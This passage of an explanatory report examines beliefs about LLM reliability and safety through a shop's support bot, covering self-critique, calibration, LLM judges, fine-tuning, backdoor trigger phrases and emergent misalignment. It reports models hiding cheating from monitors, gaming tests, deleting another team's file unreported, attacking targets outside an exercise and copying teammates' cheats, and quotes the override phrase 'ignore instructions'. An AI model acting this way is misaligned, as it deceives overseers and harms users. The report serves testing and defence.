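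change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Suppose critique fixes 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, critique fixes 120 of every 1,000 answers and spoils 12. If the model starts at 95%, critique fixes 15 and spoils 19, so the same critique lowers its accuracy. To break even at 95%, critique has to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

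Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, some of them trained to reason, on up to three tasks each. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Among the reasoning models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. About half of Phi's first attempts ran out of tokens before they finished, so its result is weak evidence about models with enough tokens to finish.

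The wording of the critique also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions on the reading task, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pressing the model to change its answer introduced more errors than it corrected.

#### When self-critique works

More encouraging results come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They included SAT problems, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole logical formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the formula one clause at a time. The table compares these problems with difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions:

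| Model | SAT, before → after critique | Reasoning questions, before → after critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |

The critique turned 38% of Claude Haiku's right answers on the reasoning questions into wrong ones. It also fixed about the same number of wrong answers, so the average score hardly changed, and an engineer who looked only at the average would miss the new errors.

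Gemini 3 Pro gained little, partly because it had few errors left to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason, which would make a second prompt less necessary. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this ability. When the researchers planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models, the models often corrected them as they continued writing.

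*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model never learned. If the bot has never seen the shop's policy, it can reread its answer of "30 days" repeatedly and find nothing wrong.

Outside feedback has a much better record than self-critique. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across earlier studies of arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-critique alone had mixed and often negative effects, while stronger outside feedback beat the baseline in every study listed. The comparison slightly favors outside feedback because some of the studies used the answer key to decide when to stop.

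In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model first criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles. The developers then train the model on the results, which changes its parameters. Engineers can easily mistake this method for a self-critique prompt, but pasting a list of principles into a prompt and asking for a revision only produces a revised answer and leaves the parameters unchanged.

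The belief that asking a model to critique its answer removes errors *holds in part*. Self-critique works best on answers the model can check step by step, and it can make results worse when the first answers are mostly right.

### Can you trust a model's stated confidence?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a shop's bot answers 100 customer questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the shop sends these answers to customers without a human check, it will expect 10 wrong answers and get 30.

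Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the bot also answered 100 questions at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its gaps would be 20 points and zero, and its expected calibration error would be 0.10.

The Brier score measures each answer separately. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The bot's 100 answers at 90% confidence score 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If it had stated 70% confidence instead, it would have scored 0.21.

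A model's stated confidence is part of the text it writes, so it can differ from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Recent measurements vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to be underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models scored better than the study's human tester.

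*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from documents. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 questions with clean documents, which implies about two wrong answers, but it got 21 wrong.

That pattern makes a confidence threshold nearly useless. On the buried version, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. The figures imply that it got 26 questions wrong, 22 of them with at least 90% confidence. If the shop sent every answer below 90% to staff, they would catch only four of the errors.

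A model with a low average calibration error can still be far off at some confidence levels. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the three best models had average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13. GPT-5.2 was off by less than a percentage point when it gave its highest confidence rating, but by as much as 50 points at another level. Most of the models tested were badly overconfident at the top of the scale, where an engineer would want to rely on them.

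#### Ranking answers by confidence

An overconfident model can still be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It rated its chances on each, then tried 87 of them. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen solved problem would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings.

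So stated confidence *holds in part* as a guide to accuracy, and a team has to check how closely the two match for its own model and questions. The shop could give its bot a few hundred questions with known answers and measure its accuracy at each confidence level. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, the application should treat "90%" as 70%. The shop would need to repeat the test after changing the model.

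### Is a second model an adequate judge?

Teams use LLM judges to compare prompts during testing and to approve replies in live products. A judge can be useful because checking an answer is sometimes easier than writing one, and because a judge given the policy and a list of criteria has only one task. But judges can also respond to things unrelated to quality.

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Suppose the engineer compares 100 pairs of replies from an old prompt and a new one. In 60 pairs, the judge chooses based on the replies themselves, and each prompt wins 30. In the other 40, it picks whichever reply comes first. The new prompt then wins 70 to 30 if its replies always come first, and loses 70 to 30 if they always come second. The engineer can detect the bias by running every comparison in both orders, and can count a pair as a tie when the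 verdict changes.

Length bias leads a judge model to rate longer answers higher, so it might choose three polite paragraphs with the wrong deadline over one sentence with the right one. Judges can also rate well-structured answers higher, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of expert roles. An engineer can reduce both effects by replacing the question of which reply is better with a narrower one, such as whether the deadline in the reply matches the policy.

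Self-preference bias makes a judge favour text from its own model or model family. A judge built on the same model may also repeat the bot's mistakes. Suppose the bot gets 50 of 1,000 deadlines wrong. A judge that independently misses one error in ten would let five through. But if the judge misreads the policy the same way the bot did in 40 of those 50 cases, at least 40 wrong deadlines would reach customers.

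*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) offers some evidence that a separate model trained for checking can catch more errors than the model that did the work. The company Leni tested its own business agent on 400 spreadsheet tasks. After the agent edited a spreadsheet, ordinary software recalculated every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compared the results with the request. This check fixed six tasks that would otherwise have failed. When the large model that had edited the spreadsheet made the comparison instead, the check fixed only two.

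The difference is only four tasks, and Dastidar calls that experiment preliminary. Even a good check can miss most errors. In this study, about 41 tasks were still wrong before the check, which caught roughly a fifth of them and led to fixes for three-quarters of those. Most of the agent's improvement over the bare model came from its other tools and instructions.

#### How often judges agree with people

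How well a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question. McCauley and colleagues' judge, given detailed scoring rules, matched human reviewers in every check. Most of the judges in *IF-RewardBench* did worse than random guessing when the system prompt and the user conflicted.

A judge's score, high or low, doesn't carry over to the shop's replies. The shop should have staff who know the returns policy mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare their marks with those verdicts. It should look separately at the replies staff marked wrong, because if 95% of replies are right, a judge that approves everything will agree with staff 95% of the time and catch no errors.

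Judges are also a weak defence against attackers. A malicious review could contain instructions for the bot to promise a refund and for the judge to approve the promise. Fooling both models is harder than fooling one, but the judge does not enforce a hard limit on what the bot can promise.

The belief that a second model is an adequate judge *holds in part*. A judge can do well on a narrow question with clear criteria, but a team can't know whether its own judge is adequate until people have checked it.

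### Does written reasoning show why a model answered?

Engineers often read a reasoning model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. Suppose the bot writes that the kettle arrived cracked, damaged goods have a 60-day limit, and so the customer has 60 days. It might have copied the number from a customer's review instead. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer.

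Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful by adding hints about the answer to questions. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about one time in four. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign of where the answer came from.

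A model's reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. Naru News also describes 2025 research by OpenAI on a model that cheated by ending software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

#### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

OpenAI's researchers tried penalizing a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

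Google got a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

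The 61% fall is in the vocabulary, though people sometimes describe it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26%, it would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of 10%. The silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

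Models' written reasoning may also become less informative even when training doesn't penalize it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Better base models could do more without written reasoning, and some kinds of later training gave models more control over it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they improve.

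The belief that written reasoning shows why a model answered *holds in part*. If the bot's reasoning cites a customer review as the source of a deadline, the engineer has found a problem to fix. But if it cites only the policy, the engineer still has to test the bot without the review and see whether the answer changes.

### Agents that review one another

Some teams split a job between several agents and have them check each other's work. In one version, called debate, copies of a model criticize each other's answers before settling on one. Huang and colleagues compared debate with asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. With nine responses per question, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after a debate and 88.2% with a vote, so the discussion added nothing to the benefit of the extra attempts.

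*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as one agent running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The test measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

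A single agent could do the whole job. The team had eight coders and a manager who divided the work into eight parts. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a gap on one task may not carry over to another.

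The researchers tried having a dedicated reviewer check each coder, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried all three with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. None reliably closed the gap.

Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else, seems to have been the cause. Agents on a team tested the finished program on real data less often, and when they saw harmful results, they more often ignored them or left them to another agent. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

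Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, helped more than peer review, though its effect was uneven with two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to the level of a single agent with every model on the sepsis task, but left Claude Opus 4.6 about 8 points below that level on the news task.

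Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find diffusion of responsibility in the transcripts, so that part of the evidence depends on an LLM judge, although they required it to support each finding with a quotation. If the shop uses one agent to search the files, another to draft the reply and a third to correct its tone, their advice implies that one of them should be responsible for making sure the customer gets the right deadline, and should be able to change any part of the reply.

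### Which checks the shop should use

The evidence best supports checks that bring in something from outside the model, such as the policy itself or the result of a calculation:

| Possible mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | Ordinary code looks up the deadline for the item's condition and compares it with the reply |
| Invented quotation from the policy | Ordinary code searches the policy for the exact words |
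| Wrong refund amount in a message to staff | A program calculates the amount from the order |
| A reworded promise of a refund | A judge from a different model family flags the reply, and staff check a sample of the replies it approved |
| An answer the bot is unsure about | The application sends it to staff, using a confidence threshold set on the shop's own questions |

If the engineer also wants a self-critique step, they can test it on a few hundred questions with known answers. They should count how many answers it corrects and how many it makes wrong, then compare its accuracy with that of a simple vote that uses the same number of model calls.

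## Does a model that passed its safety tests stay safe in an application?

The shop's bot uses a model whose developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests and tested it before release. Many engineers conclude that an application built on such a model is safe too, and that the shop therefore doesn't need to run its own safety tests.

A model's developer can't have tested for every harm the model could do in an application. If a shop uses the model in a customer service bot, nobody outside the shop has checked whether the bot tells customers that a cracked kettle is safe to use, or promises refunds that only staff can approve. The belief that a tested model stays safe is more plausible for general harms, such as helping with fraud, but the developer tested a particular model in a particular setup, and the shop may change both.

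### One refusal is weak evidence

Suppose the shop's engineer asks the bot once how to disable a kettle's safety cut-out. The bot refuses, and the engineer marks the test as passed.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how far a safety test can be trusted. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests. Every request was sent 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

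For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a smaller number of runs gave the same label as the majority of all five seeds:

| Temperature | One run per request | Three runs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

A single run was therefore a good guide at temperature zero, where only small numerical differences and the judge's inconsistency cause variation, but it gave the wrong result for almost one request in ten at temperature one. Many of the newest models no longer let engineers lower the temperature, so the last row is closer to what a team would face today. Larsen didn't test larger models, which may be more consistent.

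These percentages overstate how reliable a single run is, because that run is one of the five it is compared with. A majority is also the wrong standard for safety. If the bot refuses the cut-out question 80% of the time, the majority label is "refusal" and most single tests will match it, but one in five customers who ask will still get the instructions.

Even ten tests would miss a 20% failure rate 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). As a rule of thumb, an engineer who sees *n* refusals and no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the bot fails less than 1% of the time on one request takes about 300 refusals in a row.

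Most of the instability came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. With Llama 3.1 8B, this was true of 89% of the requests for copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Some changes were only between refusing and giving partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

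Larsen recommends low temperatures for applications where safety is critical, but a model that answers consistently can still be unsafe. In this experiment, the models complied with harmful requests least often at a temperature of 1, perhaps because some of their answers no longer made sense.

An attacker can exploit a model's inconsistency by repeating a request. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once, and for the median combination among those 454, an attacker would need two tries on average. That means the model complies about half the time, so many of these were requests the model never reliably refused, although Larsen presents the result as a weakness even in requests that models usually refuse.

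### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

The shop might fine-tune its model on old support conversations to teach it the house style. In ordinary fine-tuning, the software adjusts the model's parameters to minimize this sum over the training examples:

loss = Σᵢ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the system prompt in example *i*, *u*ᵢ is the user's message, and *a*ᵢ is the reply the shop wants. The sum does not reward the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests. If every example shows a helpful answer, training can make the model more willing to answer in general.

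Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which are now old models. They used 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the models' makers prohibit. The table gives the share of responses to which a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
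|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obedient | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The first three rows concern people who want to remove a model's safeguards. The last two matter more to the shop because they show that a team can weaken refusals by accident. The damage varied by category, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among those that got worse. A quick test with a question about violence could therefore miss the damage.

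With Llama-2, a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step) and smaller batches of examples also generally did more damage to safety.

Adding refusal examples to the fine-tuning data restored only part of the lost safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 of them into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 worked no better.

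Teams that download a model someone else has fine-tuned also risk getting one that misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this. It gave the worst kind of response to 4.2% of the harmful instructions without the phrase and 63.3% with it, so an ordinary safety test, which wouldn't include the phrase, would have found little wrong.

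#### When the model still refuses

A fine-tuned model can also become harmful in ways that a test of refusals doesn't measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested that a bored user take old medicines, and it said that AI should enslave humans.

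On a set of such questions chosen to reveal the problem, the share of these answers rose from 0% to 20%, and to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. Because the questions were selected this way, the rates don't predict how often a customer asking about kettles would get a malicious answer.

The fine-tuned models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. If the shop checked only that its bot refused to help with fraud, it could approve a model that gives dangerous advice to people who ask innocent questions.

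Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. They cite other researchers who produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, at rates of up to 40%.

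The shop should check the content of its old support conversations before training on them. A set full of agents misleading customers about faults would be a poor choice. But these experiments used data made up largely or entirely of bad answers, so they don't show that a few mistakes in thousands of good conversations would have the same effect.

The format of a test matters too. GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in JSON or as Python text, formats closer to its training data. If the shop's bot replies in JSON, the engineer should test it that way. The engineer should also vary the questions, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage differed between questions. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would get worse. Changing the learning schedule didn't give them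 a clearly safer model that had learned the task equally well.

### Does compression preserve safety?

Teams that run their own models often quantize them, which means storing the parameters at lower precision. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds most parameters, which shifts the scores the model gives each token.

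We should expect quantization to change borderline refusals before firm ones. In an invented example, the bot's reply to a doubtful request has a 60% chance of beginning with a refusal and a 40% chance of beginning with an answer, so the two logits are 0.41 apart. If quantization shifts that gap by 0.5 towards answering, the refusal's probability falls to 48%, and greedy decoding switches from always refusing to always answering. If the refusal had started at 99.9%, the same shift would leave it above 99.8%.

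None of the studies discussed here compared a model's refusals before and after quantization, so this arithmetic gives a reason to test but doesn't estimate the harm. The test has to include the original model because rounding changes the parameters permanently. The compressed model may give the same wrong answer in every run, and if it were tested alone, that consistency could be mistaken for reliability.

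### Can a model change while its name stays the same?

A hosted model can change even if the teams that use it do nothing. Thureck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and others in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

That result is about arithmetic and doesn't show that GPT-4 became less safe, or even less able. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that started calling nearly everything composite would score about 50%. But the reason for the change made little difference to someone whose application depended on the old answers.

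More recently, Google has rerouted Gemini 3.5 Flash requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can leave an application running on a model its engineers never tested. A provider can also alter what users see by changing the filters around a model, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

Some providers offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed. Qi and colleagues, for example, used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout. The shop should use a dated version if one is available, find out when the provider will withdraw it, and rerun the same safety tests on a schedule. Chance could easily explain a small drop between runs, such as from 190 refusals out of 200 harmful requests last month to 186 this month, but the shop would need to investigate a fall to 170.

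### Are newer or larger models safer?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, can partly check whether a team would avoid these problems by always moving to the latest model. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

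The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Some of the results were:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model's release date alone is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the two GPT-6.2 models all came out between November 12 and 18, and their cheating rates range from 0.8% to 18.6%. Among models from the same developer, newer ones tended to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

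The ranking can't show whether size matters, because it doesn't include the models' sizes. Betley and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that more capable models are safer, since the stronger models were the ones that became broadly misaligned after narrow training.

Small gaps in the ranking may also be due to chance. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

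How safe OpenAI's models look depends heavily on the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simulations in which models had to complete a cybersecurity exercise. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different versions and different behaviour, but a team that read only one of them would be misled.

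The ranking of models changes again for prompt injection. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken the first seven places for reward hacking. The shop's bot reads reviews and doesn't do long tasks on its own, so the injection ranking is more relevant to it.

#### Models that work alongside other models

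An agent that behaves well when tested alone may not do so in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

The cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop others from copying it, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A team that uses several agents should therefore test them together, and could try removing rejected work from their shared record.

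### Which protections carry over?

An application built on a well-trained model keeps much of that model's safety. In Larsen's experiment, 72% to 82% of the harmful requests got the same label in all 20 runs, and most responses were refusals. This training seems most dependable for clearly dangerous requests.

Protections outside the model can carry over too. AISI had to switch off classifiers designed to block unsanctioned cyber activity before it could measure what GPT-6 Astra would attempt by itself. In Maiorano's test of a programming tutor, the provider's safety system stopped many of the attacks that the tutor's own filter had missed. A team that uses a hosted model may get this protection without any work, but if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it has to supply its own filters.

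The belief that a model stays safe in an application because it passed its developer's tests *holds in part* if the team uses the unmodified model through the developer's service. It is *false* as a general rule for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. The shop needs its own tests in both cases, because the developer's tests didn't cover its refund rules or its kettles.

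Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of what else to test. The site collects public complaints about AI agents and has published 3,607 of them, which an LLM sorted into categories. Overeagerness is the largest named category, at 43%, while reward hacking accounts for 6%. About 3% of the reports describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents misbehave, because people don't post about sessions that went well.

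The shop could start with a few hundred test messages. Some should ask for clearly dangerous help, some should only sound dangerous, and some should be ordinary questions where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use. Others should give the bot a chance to do more than the customer asked, such as sending an email when the customer wanted only a deadline. The engineer should send each message several times through the whole application, with its real system prompt, filters and tools, and count every harmful reply, even when most replies to that message are safe.

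## What do courses, guides and hiring material teach?

Suppose the shop hires a second engineer. The candidate has taken an online course, read the model makers' documentation and practised with lists of interview questions, and the shop's recruiter has a guide with sample answers. All of this material passes on beliefs about LLMs. It is evidence of what people teach, but only experiments can show whether the beliefs are true.

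### Documentation and courses

The model makers' own pages are mostly right about whether temperature zero makes output repeatable. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby library, warns that "even with temperature of 0.0, the results will not be fully deterministic". OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* tells developers that generated content is non-deterministic. Companies that build on these models can still promise more than the makers do. For example, Agno, which makes a framework for LLM applications, titled a 2026 changelog entry *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output*.

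OpenAI is less clear about whether a low temperature makes answers truer. One of its help articles warns that temperature is not the same as "truthfulness", but then recommends zero as best for "truthful Q&A". Readers could easily remember only the recommendation. The experiments described earlier found little difference in accuracy between temperatures of zero and one, and OpenAI's newest models don't accept the setting.

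Official advice about delimiters began as advice about clarity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*, OpenAI's guide recommended giving the chatbot an expert role and using triple quotes to identify parts of a query. The notebook for Fulford and Ng's 2023 course, copied on hamel.dev, gives as its first tactic using delimiters to "clearly indicate distinct parts of the input". The course's video also presented them as a defence against prompt injection.

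In *How to prevent prompt injection in chatbot example*, a thread on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, a learner called gilme recalled using delimiters "to help combat prompt injection" and asked how to do the same in a chatbot. One person replied that delimiters are still useful for referring to something, which is the original advice about clarity. Another replied that they "should still help" and linked to an article about other measures. Delimiters do stop some attacks, but neither reply mentioned that an attacker can adapt to them.

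A quiz can teach a mistaken belief even to a learner who picks the right answer. *Prompt Engineering*, a course page from the security company Trend Micro, asks which settings suit product descriptions for an online shop. According to the feedback on one of the wrong options, zero temperature produces "completely deterministic results". The feedback on the right option, a temperature of 0.7, says that this setting keeps the text consistent enough "to ensure accuracy", which no temperature can do.

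The same page gives better advice about "think step by step". It teaches the phrase for older models, but warns that it may hinder models with built-in reasoning and recommends a plain request such as "Solve 3x + 7 = 22" for those. According to a banner on the page, nobody has reviewed or edited it yet.

### A recruiter's scoring guide

*100 AI Engineer Interview Questions with Answers*, an April 2026 guide from the recruitment company Taggd, gives recruiters a list of concepts that a strong answer to each question covers, an example of a strong answer and a weak one, and a cue about what to listen for. Recruiters score each answer from 1 to 5. Candidates should average at least 3.5 for a conditional offer, and preferably at least 4 on the questions most important to the role.

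The scale mainly measures how many of the listed concepts a candidate covers. A 4 requires most of them, and a 5 requires all of them plus real project experience and a clear account of the trade-offs. Only the description of a 1 mentions incorrect answers. A recruiter who isn't an engineer can check an answer only by comparing it with the printed one, so a candidate who repeats a mistake in the guide may score higher than one who corrects it.

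#### Hallucination

The strong answer on hallucination lists six remedies: using retrieval, taking the majority of several answers, verifying claims one by one, checking facts against a knowledge base, lowering the temperature, and asking the model to critique its own output. Retrieval and outside checks have the best evidence. Lowering the temperature has little, and it also undermines the majority vote, which is useful only if the answers can differ. If the shop's bot gives "30 days" a probability of 0.4 and "60 days" 0.6, nine samples at temperature zero will usually all be "60 days", which is no more informative than one sample.

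The remedy about critique equates "Constitutional AI" with critique prompts. Thirteen questions later, Taggd contradicts this by correctly describing Constitutional AI as a method for training a model.

The guide's list of concepts that a strong answer on hallucination must cover includes neither temperature nor self-critique, so a candidate could leave both out and still get a 5. But the list for the question on prompt engineering includes role prompting and temperature. A candidate who knows that expert roles don't make answers more accurate should still mention them, and could explain that they are useful for style.

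#### Prompt injection

The strong interview answer on prompt injection starts with filtering suspicious patterns, such as "ignore instructions" and delimiter characters, and "input sanitization" is one of the concepts the recruiter listens for. An attacker can get past such a filter by rewording the attack.

Taggd recommends "privilege separation", which is a good principle, but explains it wrongly. It suggests using structured formats to keep user input at a different privilege level from the system's instructions. No message format can do this, so privilege limits have to apply to the model's tools.

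The rest of the answer is much better. It recommends checking the model's output before anything acts on it, keeping logs, and running model-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm even when an injection succeeds. The guide also tells recruiters to ask about malicious web pages, which many candidates might overlook. In a separate answer about agents, it recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as sending emails or making payments.

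#### Temperature

On temperature, Taggd's example of a weak answer contains a safer claim than its strong one. In the weak answer, a lower temperature is "more deterministic", while in the strong answer, temperature zero "makes sampling deterministic". The strong version is true of the sampling step alone. The calculations before sampling can vary, so, as the newsletter writer zansara puts it, "sampling determinism is not the same thing as system determinism". Taggd probably rates the weak answer as weak because it is so short, but a recruiter could easily conclude that the word "more" is the mistake.

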